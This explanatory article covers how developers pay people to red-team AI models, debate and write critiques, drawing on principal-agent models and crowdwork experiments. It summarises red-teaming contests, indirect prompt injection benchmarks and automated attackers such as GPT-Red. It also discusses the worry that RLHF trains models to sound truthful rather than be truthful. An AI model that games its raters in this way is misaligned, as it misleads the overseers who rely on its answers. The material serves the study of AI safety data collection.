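# Incentive design for people who write adversarial and persuasive training data

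## Why people are paid to attack, persuade and criticise

Companies that build AI models pay people to work against those models, and sometimes against each other. Some of these people try to make a chatbot misbehave. Others argue for an answer they did not choose and may not believe, or write down what is wrong with a piece of text. The companies then train new models on the results or use them as tests. A contributor is anyone who produces attacks, arguments or critiques for pay or another reward. Incentive design here means deciding what to pay for, such as an hour of work, a successful attack, a judge's vote or a rank in a contest. Contributors tend to write what pays, so a careless pay rule can affect what a model learns.

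There is little published information about pay. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods for attacking AI models, 38 of which relied on people. They list twelve of those 38 as having offered money and two as having offered something else, and don't list the rest under either heading. The pay they report ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours' work by cybersecurity professionals.

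### The three jobs

A red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can record the failure and fix it. Reflection bought 1,000 hours of this work from the vendor Handshake and 500 from another vendor, Mercor, while building Beam, a language model released in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists subjects ranging from chemical weapons to privacy violations and self-harm. The red-teamers attacked successive versions of the model, and Reflection used the failures from earlier rounds in training. Developers buy this work to get breaks, which are attempts they accept as having produced the forbidden behaviour. They most want to find unexpected kinds of break before the public does.

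In a debate, two people argue for different assigned answers to a question, and a judge reads both sides and says how likely each answer is. Twelve of the nineteen participants in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) came from the New York University debate team. Two debaters could read a science-fiction story, and one defended the correct answer to a question about it while the other defended a wrong answer. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. The researchers wanted skilled lying as much as skilled truth-telling, because the debaters stand in for future AI systems that know more than their overseers. Some projects instead use an arrangement called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer without an opponent.

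A critique writer explains what is good or bad about a piece of work. For the dataset in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators each compared two pieces of writing on the same brief, such as two film reviews or two short stories, and wrote detailed assessments of both. A language model then merged the three annotators' remarks, cut the vague ones and resolved conflicts. Collecting only a verdict, A or B, would have taken much less effort, but the buyer pays for explanations because it wants to train a model that reaches its verdicts for the right reasons.

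### How the work reaches a model

The most direct use of attacks is to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". In a 2021 exercise at Meta that Feffer and colleagues describe, people chatted with a bot, tried to make it produce offensive language, and flagged its replies as acceptable or not. A classifier trained on such labelled failures can screen new replies. The attacks matter because ordinary conversation contains few failures, and most of those are obvious.

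A second method uses people's preferences. Someone reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a preference model (also called a reward model), which scores any answer. In the usual version, if one answer scores *d* points more than the other, the model predicts that a person would prefer it with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. That is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the gap is two points. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices.

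In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers, the preference model scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People never see most of the answers it rewards, because the preference model scores them in people's place. For a pair of replies used to train the preference model, a red-teamer can supply the harmful reply and someone else can supply a safe reply to the same request.

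Human critiques are also used to train reward models. Some newer reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing between them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out that rewarding only the choice can reinforce worthless critiques, because a model with just two options can pick the right one after a worthless critique. They use human critiques to develop a checklist of points that a sound critique should cover. A right choice scores one, plus a bonus that rises with the share of the checklist the critique gets right, while a wrong choice scores zero. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a simpler method, giving a bonus for overlap between the main arguments of the model's critique and those of a person's. It also withholds the bonus when the choice is wrong.

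Developers can also train a model to imitate the submissions directly. Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset for this sort of use. Attacks can be imitated too. Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems, trained its automated attacker Shade partly on techniques people used in its public contests, according to Reflection, which used Shade to test Beam. So a contributor's best ideas may help train a program that later does the same job.

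Other submissions are used only to test models. People wrote all 1,500 conversations in Reflection's test of how its models handle harmful and harmless requests, and in about half of them the user tries to get round the model's safeguards. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest whose organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks from the entries as a benchmark. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page, email or file that an AI system reads while doing a task. The organisers also gave each participating lab the full data on attacks against its own models.

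Attacks used to test models become less useful as the models improve. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) took attacks that people had written for a 2025 contest and reran them against OpenAI's later model GPT-5.6. None of them truly worked. Developers therefore can't use those attacks to distinguish a strong model from a slightly stronger one, and have to find new attacks to do so.

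### Why this is not ordinary labelling

Writing adversarial or persuasive training data has very little in common with labelling whether photographs show a dog. Each photograph has a fixed right answer, so the buyer can give it to five people and take the majority view, and one careless labeller does little harm.

Success in adversarial work depends on the opponent as well as the worker's skill. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that in the company's first public contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes but took many hours to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same red-teamer would therefore have seemed far more skilled against some targets than others. The attack success rate, which is breaks divided by attempts, reflects both the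 red-teamer's skill and the target's resistance. A debater's results likewise depend on the opponent's skill, and also on the judge's attention.

The best work is also rare, and several mediocre attacks cannot replace one that exposes a new weakness. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, which suggests that credentials are a poor guide to whom to hire. Fredrikson also told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because the targets are now agents (systems that browse and act on a user's behalf) and setting up an attack on one takes more technical skill. His firm sells this expertise, so his claim calls for some caution, and he does think that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Li and colleagues note that good critiques are expensive to collect,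 so only a small part of the available preference data includes any.

It is also hard to tell good work from bad by reading it. People can disagree even about what a model did. Reflection had three annotators classify each of 600 replies as an answer, a refusal, a redirection to something safer, and so on. Their agreement was 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It rose to 0.8 when refusals and redirections were counted as one category. Those annotators could read the whole reply. Someone judging an argument about a story they haven't read, or about physics, has much less to go on, and a capable writer's false argument may look just like a true one.

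The text also may not show how much work went into it. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had been fired for having AI do their work.

### The physicist and the layperson

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran experiments in which people debated before a judge. They illustrated the underlying worry with an example. If you hire a physicist to answer physics questions and pay according to how good the answers look to a layperson, the physicist has reason to give lazy and incorrect answers. Checking a calculation takes time and the layperson cannot see whether anyone did it, whereas a confident, clear style takes less effort and is visible immediately.

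The team cared about the physicist mainly as a stand-in for an AI system that knows far more physics than its human raters and gets its reward from their ratings. Michael and colleagues likewise argue that if raters in RLHF cannot tell true answers from false ones, training will produce models that sound truthful, whether or not they are. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half of the time, whereas a model trained with RLHF might only drift into doing so.

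The OpenAI team treated paying human experts as a test of how to reward AI systems. If laypeople can find a payment scheme that reliably gets helpful answers from experts, a similar scheme might work for training AI. If they can't, it will probably also be hard to train AI systems with superhuman expertise on open-ended tasks.

The second half of that inference looks stronger than the first. A human expert tries a handful of strategies over a few months, and has a reputation to protect and usually a conscience. Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, and a search of that size could easily find a loophole that nineteen debaters missed. A scheme that fails with people has failed against the weaker search, though people also get tired and bored, and failures for those reasons don't carry over to machines.

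### What people still do in late 2026

Automated attackers now do part of the red-teamer's job better than people. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, rewarding it for making other models fail and rewarding those models for resisting, and both kept improving. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from the 2025 contest, where it found substantially more working attacks than the human contestants had. Even GPT-5.5, without special training or a chance to test its attack on the target first, did about as well as the contestants.

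But people had designed those scenarios. GPT-Red received a goal and a place to put its attack, and searched for wording that worked. Wallace and colleagues caution, without having measured it, that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from studies of practice. It finds that automation widens coverage but cannot supply the understanding of context and the ethical reasoning needed to spot real-world harms.

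Developers' purchases are also some evidence that human attackers are still useful. In November 2026, Reflection was using its own automated attackers and had also hired Shade, but it still paid for 1,500 hours of human red-teaming. Its safety staff reviewed the violations its own automated attackers found to decide whether each one really broke the company's policy. Gray Swan requires a person to operate each AI agent in its public contests.

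Models have largely replaced people as the debaters in debate research. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates against copies of themselves and found that AI judges then answered more accurately. They found no such link for models trained to persuade without an opponent.

People may still have a place as judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Human judges went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. Most AI judges showed no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The result suggests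 that debate can change the minds of people who start out wrong, and that a developer cannot simply swap in a weaker model and expect the same effect. It does not show that people judge better than models, because the people started below the 50% that random guessing would score, and those two AI judges had much less room to improve.

Human-written critiques set a standard that models then apply to more examples. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training comparisons. A model learned from these what a sound critique should mention, then wrote the checklists for the other 48,000.

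## Choosing what pay should depend on

Whoever hires contributors must first decide whether to pay for time, for each item (one conversation, one critique), for each success (one break, one judge persuaded), or for rank among the contributors. They can also combine these, for example by paying an hourly wage plus a bonus for each break. A vendor that sells red-teaming by the hour, as Reflection's did, can still pay its own workers on some other basis.

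### Effort the buyer cannot see

What pay depends on would matter less if developers could see how hard red-teamers tried. Developers see only the results, while red-teamers decide how much effort to put in. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the developer as the principal and the red-teamer as the agent.

Suppose the red-teamer chooses how many serious attempts to make in a day, $e$, and each attempt brings in $b$ dollars on average. Attempts get more tiring as the day goes on, so their total cost to the red-teamer is $ce^2/2$, where $c$ measures how fast fatigue builds up. The red-teamer picks the $e$ that maximises

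$$be-\frac{ce^2}{2}.$$

One more attempt earns the red-teamer $b$ and costs them about $ce$, so they gain by continuing until the two are equal, at $e=b/c$. With $b=10$ and $c=2$, the red-teamer makes five attempts, earning 50 dollars at a cost of 25, for a net gain of 25 dollars. Making four or six attempts would net 24 dollars.

An hourly wage does not change with the number of attempts, so $b$ is zero and the model predicts no attempts at all. People on hourly pay do work, because they enjoy it, feel obliged to, or expect the buyer to drop them if they don't. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, include such motives in their model as an extra reward for effort, $m$. Effort becomes $e=(b+m)/c$, and if $m$ is 4, the same red-teamer makes two attempts a day on an hourly wage and seven with the 10-dollar incentive.

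Paying for breaks rather than attempts makes a red-teamer's income depend partly on luck. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a payment of 100 dollars per break makes $b$ equal to 10. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds on the next, better-defended model, $b$ drops to 5, and a red-teamer with no other motive cuts back from 5 attempts a day to 2.5. A fixed price per break therefore buys less effort as models' defenses improve. Income also becomes erratic. Even when one attempt in ten succeeds, someone who makes five attempts a day earns nothing on 59% of days.

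People seem to work less for uncertain pay. DellaVigna and Pope had 9,861 workers alternately press two keys for ten minutes on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for money. Everyone got $1, and most groups could also earn a bonus. Workers offered one cent per 100 points scored 2,029 points on average. Those offered a 1% chance of $1 per 100 points scored 1,896, although the average payment per point was the same.

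In the same experiment, effort responded far less to money than $e=b/c$ predicts. The formula implies that a tenfold bonus produces ten times the effort. Workers with no bonus scored 1,521. A bonus of one cent per 100 points raised that to 2,029, but ten cents raised it only to 2,175, another 7%. People can only press keys so fast, and a red-teamer with a free afternoon may be able to increase their effort more. Still, these results are a reason to try a modest bonus before offering a large one.

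Some recent work applies the hidden-effort model to people who label data for language models. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a company checks a sample of each annotator's work and pays a bonus if the sample passes a test. Because annotators respond strategically, extra checks improve the test much more slowly than standard statistics would predict. Liu, Wang and colleagues ask in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) how many checked samples a simple bonus contract needs to perform almost as well as a contract would if the company could observe quality perfectly.

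### Counting breaks and losing novelty

A red-teamer's job includes producing breaks, which a developer can count, and finding new kinds of break, which is much harder to measure. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) shows that in jobs like this, a strong bonus for the part the employer counts draws effort away from the part the employer doesn't.

Suppose a red-teamer spends $x$ hours a day on variants of attacks that already work, at one break an hour, and $y$ hours looking for new kinds of attack, which seldom pay off the same day. The developer pays $b$ dollars per break. Professional pride makes an hour of either kind worth 60 dollars to the red-teamer, and the day's work costs the red-teamer $10(x^2+y^2+xy)$. The $xy$ term is there because both kinds of work draw on the same energy, so an hour of one makes the other more tiring. The red-teamer maximises

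$$(60+b)x+60y-10(x^2+y^2+xy),$$

and, for bonuses up to 60 dollars, the best choice is $x=2+b/15$ and $y=2-b/30$.

With no bonus, the red-teamer spends two hours on variants and two hours searching for new attacks. With a bonus of $30 per break, the red-teamer spends four hours on variants and one hour searching. With a bonus of $60, the red-teamer spends six hours on variants and none searching. Compared with no bonus, the $60 bonus triples the number of breaks and gets the red-teamer to work longer, but the developer gets no search for new attacks. If an hour on variants is worth $100 to the developer and an hour of searching is worth $400, the day's work is worth $1,000 with no bonus, $800 with the $30 bonus and $600 with the $60 bonus, before subtracting the bonuses themselves.

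These figures depend on assumptions that a developer could reasonably dispute. Each extra $30 of bonus adds two hours of work on variants and removes one hour of searching, so it would raise the value of the work if an hour on variants were worth more than half as much as an hour of searching. If the two activities did not compete for energy, the bonus would not reduce searching. It could increase searching if finding a new kind of attack quickly led to dozens of breaks.

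Holmström and Milgrom could use this reasoning to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses, which simpler models could not explain. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from narrow models of pay for performance to a broader view in which firms also rely heavily on tools other than money. A developer can use such tools by assigning some red-teamers to known attacks and putting others on a flat wage to search for new ones. It can also refuse to count a second break of the same kind, although someone then has to decide which breaks are the same.

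### How the basis of pay changes the work

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared three ways of paying MTurk workers for an astronomy task. Workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked dips that might come from a planet passing in front of it. Astronomers had added artificial dips to the graphs, so the researchers knew the right answers. They paid one group per mark, one per graph and one per minute, at rates meant to come to about $4.80 an hour, and no group's pay depended on accuracy.

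| Paid for | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were right | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Each graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Each minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers paid for each dip they marked made about 40% more marks than those paid for their time, and got more of them wrong. The errors need not have been deliberate cheating. Mao and colleagues had wondered beforehand whether workers paid this way might "see" more dips without being overtly dishonest. A red-teamer paid for each break might make the same mistake when judging a borderline reply.

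Workers paid by the minute were the most accurate, but at these rates each graph cost about 4.6 cents, compared with 3.3 cents when workers were paid by the graph. They were also idle for 15% of the time, compared with about 10% in the other groups. The researchers had set rules to limit the worst abuses. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on a graph, could make at most eight marks on it, and lost the task after three idle minutes. Without such limits, all three schemes would probably have done worse.

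Pay per item has worked well in some firms. Mao and colleagues cite Lazear's study of Safelite, a car windscreen fitter whose productivity rose 44% when it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. Safelite also had a policy that discouraged careless work. Customers are likely to come back if they get a bad windscreen, but a shallow critique may go straight into a training set.

Raising the rate of pay seems to do less than changing what pay depends on. Mason and Watts (2009) let MTurk workers choose how many tasks to do at a fixed payment each, and found that workers who were paid more did more tasks but didn't do them any better. They put this down to anchoring, where people on higher pay also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people on lower pay. Workers did put in more effort when they had to finish a whole bundle of tasks to get paid than when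 they were paid for each one.

Yin, Chen and Sun found something similar for accuracy bonuses in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013). The size of the bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two tasks in a row, their effort and quality on the second rose if the bonus had gone up and fell if it had gone down. A project that starts with generous bonuses and later cuts them may therefore get lower-quality work.

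### When a bonus for quality helps

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tried to find out why earlier studies of bonuses disagreed. In their first experiment, 1,000 MTurk workers proofread articles containing 20 planted spelling mistakes, for a base payment of $0.50. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. This group found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. Workers who got the extra $1 unconditionally did about as well, but they cost $1.50 each, while those who had to earn it cost $0.97 on average.

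The simple effort model cannot explain why an unconditional payment improved the work. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers never regard a payment as truly unconditional, because on MTurk a buyer can reject poor work and pay nothing. When they guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single mistake, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer. Their revised model has the worker choose a quality level $q$ to maximise

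$$p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q)+b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q)-c(q),$$

where $p$ is the base payment, $b$ the bonus and $c(q)$ the cost of working to that standard. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. A higher base payment raises quality because the worker has more to lose from a rejection. Ho and colleagues think this may also explain why higher pay did not improve quality for Mason and Watts, whose instructions may have given workers a clearer idea of how much work was enough.

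Another possible explanation is gratitude. An earlier study on oDesk, a site for longer jobs, found that people worked harder after a surprise raise. Ho and colleagues tested this with 800 workers who compared pairs of pictures and said whether they were identical. Workers who were promised $0.50 and then learned of a surprise $1 did as well as those promised $1.50 at the start, and both groups did better than workers offered only $0.50. Workers who could earn the extra $1 only by getting 80% of the pairs right did best. The surprise itself made no visible difference, though these tasks took about nine minutes and the oDesk jobs took hours.

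A five-cent bonus for good proofreading had little or no effect, but across bonuses of up to $1, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. The exact threshold for earning the bonus mattered less. Asking workers to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes others found gave similar results, but asking for 100% brought no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers told to find "at least 5" mistakes did markedly worse than those told to find 25%, although the two thresholds were nearly the same because there were 20 mistakes. Workers given the percentage may have aimed higher because they didn't know exactly how many mistakes they needed to find.

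On two other tasks, a bonus made almost no difference. Workers copying out handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without one, so there was little left to improve. Workers transcribing speech in heavy accents were only 75.4% accurate, but none of three bonus schemes helped them, probably because they could not make out the words however hard they listened. Workers who took longer did no better on either task, whereas in proofreading each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found.

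Ho and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot with fixed pay, to see whether people who spend more time produce better work. If they don't, a bonus is unlikely to help. The test is sensible but can mislead, because conscientious people may be both slower and better, and paying careless people to slow down might not improve their work.

Red-teaming could look like any of these tasks, depending on the target. A weak model that anyone can break in minutes is like the handwriting task. A strong model may be like the accented speech task for most contributors, who could try all week and find nothing. Money is then better spent on finding more skilled people. Performance pay helps most between these extremes. Even very large rewards do not seem to overcome limits of ability. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, describes a study of common reasoning errors in Nairobi that offered rewards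 worth more than a month's pay. People spent 40% longer on their answers, but their performance improved marginally or not at all.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment with 307 people labelling images, in which clear rules and financial incentives both made the work more accurate but slower. In a survey of MTurk workers, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73.0% of respondents said bonuses would make them try harder and 49.3% said higher pay would, but their main worry about bonuses was whether they would receive them. One worker also warned that extremely high pay makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. These are workers' own accounts of what they would do, so they deserve less weight than the experiments.

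### Can payment spoil the work?

In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that relying only on money can lower the quality of human data. People who do a task for its own sake start to think they are doing it for the reward, or feel controlled, and lose interest. The buyer then has to raise pay and tighten control, and contributors respond by doing whatever earns the money fastest, including having AI do the task. Santy and colleagues point to Wikipedia, where unpaid people produce excellent material. They would use money sparingly and have researchers collect more data from activities people enjoy, such as games.

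In the effort model, payment may reduce $m$, the contributor's other motives. Suppose that any payment cuts $m$ from 4 to 1, with $c=2$ as before. An unpaid contributor makes two attempts. A payment with $b=1$ reduces that to one attempt, and a payment with $b=10$ raises it to 5.5. In this example, a small payment leads to fewer attempts than no payment, while a large one leads to the most.

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) found in *Pay Enough*, later published as *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), that paying people a little can produce worse results than paying them nothing. They gave 160 Israeli students a 50-question quiz and 60 shekels for turning up. Students with no further payment averaged 28.4 right answers. Those paid 0.1 shekel per right answer averaged 23.1, while those paid 1 or 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected money door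 to door for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those offered a 1% commission collected 154, and those offered 10% collected 219.

People who set pay may not expect this. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students one shekel for each question a quiz-taker answered correctly, and asked whether they wanted to give the quiz-taker 0.1 of each shekel as an incentive. Forty-six chose to pay.

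The evidence that small payments do harm is weaker than the article's fame suggests. Each quiz group had 40 people, and a gap in scores as large as the one between the unpaid group and the 0.1-shekel group would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Much of the gap came from students who hardly tried. Eleven students in the 0.1-shekel group got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six in the unpaid group. Without those students, the averages are 30.7 for the 0.1-shekel group and 33.1 for the unpaid group, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

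DellaVigna and Pope tested the idea again on their key-pressing task, with more than 500 workers in each group. One group earned one cent per 1,000 points. About 35% of the 208 academic experts they surveyed expected this to produce less work than no bonus. Instead, the workers averaged 1,883 points, well above the 1,521 of the group with no bonus. That is close to the 1,893 that the effort model predicts if money displaces no other motive. This is not an exact replication, however, and key-pressing is so dull that workers may have had no enjoyment to lose, as DellaVigna and Pope acknowledge.

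Comparisons with volunteers don't show much damage from pay either. Volunteers who had marked the same astronomy graphs for free were right in 65.6% of their marks and found 51.8% of the dips, close to paid workers' results. On the hardest graphs, though, the volunteers' marks were more often right than those of workers paid per graph or per mark. The volunteers included dedicated amateur astronomers and used a somewhat different interface, so the gap may have little to do with money. A comparison with Wikipedia has the same problem, because its writers choose subjects they like. A developer that needs people to spend hundreds of hours asking a chatbot about self-harm can't count on finding volunteers.

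The experiments cannot test Santy and colleagues' concern that interest fades over months, because most of the tasks took minutes. They can point to contractors who have AI do their work as evidence, but the plain effort model predicts the same behaviour, since anyone paid for passable work will be tempted by a tool that produces it with almost no effort.

So the evidence doesn't establish that money degrades human data in general, but a narrower claim seems reasonable. Many red-teamers and debaters presumably enjoy the contest, so they have more motivation to lose than people pressing keys. Paying them a token bonus for each attack or argument would be unwise, and a decent wage with a few substantial bonuses looks safer. Nearly three decades after the quiz experiment, Gneezy takes the similarly moderate view that incentives sometimes increase effort, but small ones can undermine motivation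 and very large ones can make people choke under pressure.

### The four bases compared

The experiments above provide little evidence about pay by rank, under which a contributor's earnings also depend on how well others do. Its row in the table is based more on reasoning than on these results.

| Pay depends on | Behaviour it invites | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Slow or idle work, but also patience with hard problems | The buyer wants open-ended search or careful judgement, and can choose whom to keep on |
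| Each item | Speed, and quality just good enough to pass | Items are alike, checks are cheap, and the buyer can reject poor work |
| Each success | Repeats of whatever already works, doubtful claims of success, and avoidance of hard targets | A validator can confirm success, extra effort improves the odds, and repeats don't count |
| Rank | Great effort from likely winners, while others give up; secrecy about methods | A few outstanding entries are worth more than many ordinary ones |

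## Paying hired writers for each attack

A developer that pays for successful attacks has to define success. Many projects use a fooling bonus, which is extra pay for an example that the target model gets wrong. The contributor writes an example, sees the model's answer, and tries again if the model was right. Once the model gets one wrong, a validator (a second person or a program) checks the contributor's own answer, and the developer pays the bonus only if that answer is correct.

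### Paying for confident mistakes

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost arrived at most of these steps by trial and error. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), they tested software that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any, so checking pages at random is slow. If the software correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page it let through, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages it blocked. The researchers instead paid MTurk workers to look for pages the software got wrong.

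At first the researchers offered workers one cent for every five web addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page the software misjudged. Trusted judges, recruited separately, decided what each page really contained. This took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers later showed workers the software's verdict immediately and credited a provisional bonus, which became final when a judge confirmed the mistake.

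Instant feedback created new problems. Some workers submitted random pages and insisted that the software was wrong about them. Others looked for harmless pages that the software had blocked, which were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed but much less useful. So the researchers split the job into two tasks, one for each kind of mistake. In the task about missed hate speech, they could immediately reject any page that the software had clearly identified as hateful.

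Their last change was to tie the bonus to the software's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for a hateful page that the software classified as harmless with complete confidence, and proportionally less if its confidence was only 75%. They also earned a small bonus for a page that the software classified correctly but with little confidence. Developers can find doubtful cases by looking at the software's middling scores, but a mistake made with full confidence can go unnoticed until it causes a scandal.

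Attenberg and colleagues compared this scheme with a standard check, in which people inspected equal numbers of pages from each level of the software's confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the pages workers submitted were real mistakes, against 9% in the standard check, so a judge had to read about four pages to confirm one mistake rather than eleven. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the mistakes workers found, the software had classified the page as harmless with complete confidence.

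No group of workers got a flat bonus, so the comparison can't show how much linking the bonus to confidence added. Judges still had to check the submissions, because nearly three-quarters were not mistakes by the software, even though workers saw its verdict before they submitted a page. Some of these were doubtful cases submitted for the small bonus, but others were probably hopeful claims or honest errors by the workers.

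The mistakes also resembled each other enough that a new classifier trained on some of them could recognise others. Attenberg and colleagues took this as a sign that workers had found whole kinds of cases the software got wrong. That is probably right, though workers who reused a trick after being paid for it would produce the same pattern.

### Checking the example as well as the model

Judging a web page is fairly simple, but checking gets harder when contributors write the examples themselves, because they also supply the answer the model should give. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each MTurk worker a short passage and a label, which was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or "neither". The worker had to write a statement about the passage that fit the label but that a language model would misclassify. In one passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field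 and the crowd chants its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which is correct, but the model chose "neither".

After each attempt, workers saw the probability the model gave each of the three answers. If the model was right, they could revise the statement or write a new one, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, they explained why they thought it had failed. Two validators then checked the statement, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. Workers earned a standard rate and got the bonus only when validators confirmed their answer.

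After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model for the next one, and they raised the pay as the task got harder. In the second and third rounds, they trained several versions of the model and picked one at random for each attempt, so that workers could not rely on the quirks of a single version.

| Round | Attempts that seemed to fool the model | Attempts confirmed by validators | Confirmed share of apparent successes | Average minutes per confirmed example |
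|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% | 4.7 |

By the later rounds, about half of the apparent successes failed validation. Unconfirmed successes fell slightly, from 11% of all attempts to about 9%, while confirmed ones fell by more than half. The higher failure rate therefore doesn't mean that workers became less honest. They submitted careless or debatable examples at a fairly steady rate, but the model made fewer real mistakes, so those examples made up a larger share of the apparent successes. The third round also used more varied passages, which made the model somewhat easier to fool than Wikipedia passages alone would have.

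Nie and colleagues found that examples confirmed by validators were much more useful for training models than an equal amount of unconfirmed ones. Models trained on the unconfirmed examples from later rounds did no better than guessing. A linguist who reviewed 500 confirmed examples from each round found only 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

Nie and colleagues also suggest that trying to fool a model gives people a better incentive to work carefully than ordinary data collection does. Their evidence is that models learned more from examples written this way than from the same number of ordinary ones. But the two sets of examples also differed in length, subject and difficulty, so the later randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues is a better test.

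*WinoGAViL* (Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues, 2022) used a game that rewards contributors for writing clues that are hard for a model but that people can solve. A contributor sees between five and twelve pictures, picks two to five of them, and gives a one-word clue that connects them. "Werewolf", for example, might connect a puppy and a full moon. A small model that matches pictures with text then guesses which pictures the contributor meant, and so do three other people.

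Each guess is scored by dividing the number of pictures that both the contributor and the guesser chose by the number that either of them chose. Suppose the contributor meant three pictures, and the model picks one of those and two others. They chose five different pictures between them and agreed on one, so the model scores 20%. The contributor's fooling score is the remaining 80%. If the three people score at least 80% on average, the contributor gets a bonus for the clue:

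| Fooling score | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | None |
| 50% to just under 60% | $0.03 |
| 60% to just under 67% | $0.07 |
| 67% to just under 80% | $0.18 |
| 80% or more | $0.27 |

The condition is so strict that one inattentive guesser can cost the contributor the whole bonus. Suppose a clue points to two pictures, and two people find both while the third finds one and picks one wrong picture. The third person scores 33%, the average is 78%, and the contributor gets nothing. Of the 5,982 clues that contributors wrote, 3,568 (about 60%) met the condition.

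The test is also hard to cheat. The guessers have to find the pictures themselves, which is more demanding than agreeing with an answer they are shown. Random guessing scores between 17% and 38% on average, depending on the number of pictures, so a meaningless clue would almost never reach 80%. The guessers also earned rewards for guessing well and took turns writing clues, so they had reasons to take the job seriously.

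Contributors earned an average of $14 an hour, including bonuses, and the project paid them $2,000 in total. One said the bonus kept motivation up when connections were hard to find. Another wrote, "I went after associations that the model frequently got wrong." The bonus is meant to encourage this, though it also gives contributors a reason to repeat associations that have already worked.

### When a bad example pays better

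The basic weakness of a bonus for fooling the model is that contributors can earn it without finding a real mistake, by submitting an example labeled with the wrong answer. A good model will answer the example correctly, and the system will record that as a mistake.

Let the bonus be $B$ dollars, and suppose an honest example fools the model with probability $q$. If validators accept every honest example, it earns $qB$ on average. Now suppose that a bad example always seems to fool the model, and that validators catch it with probability $v$. It earns $(1-v)B$ on average. The bad example pays better whenever

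$$1-v>q.$$

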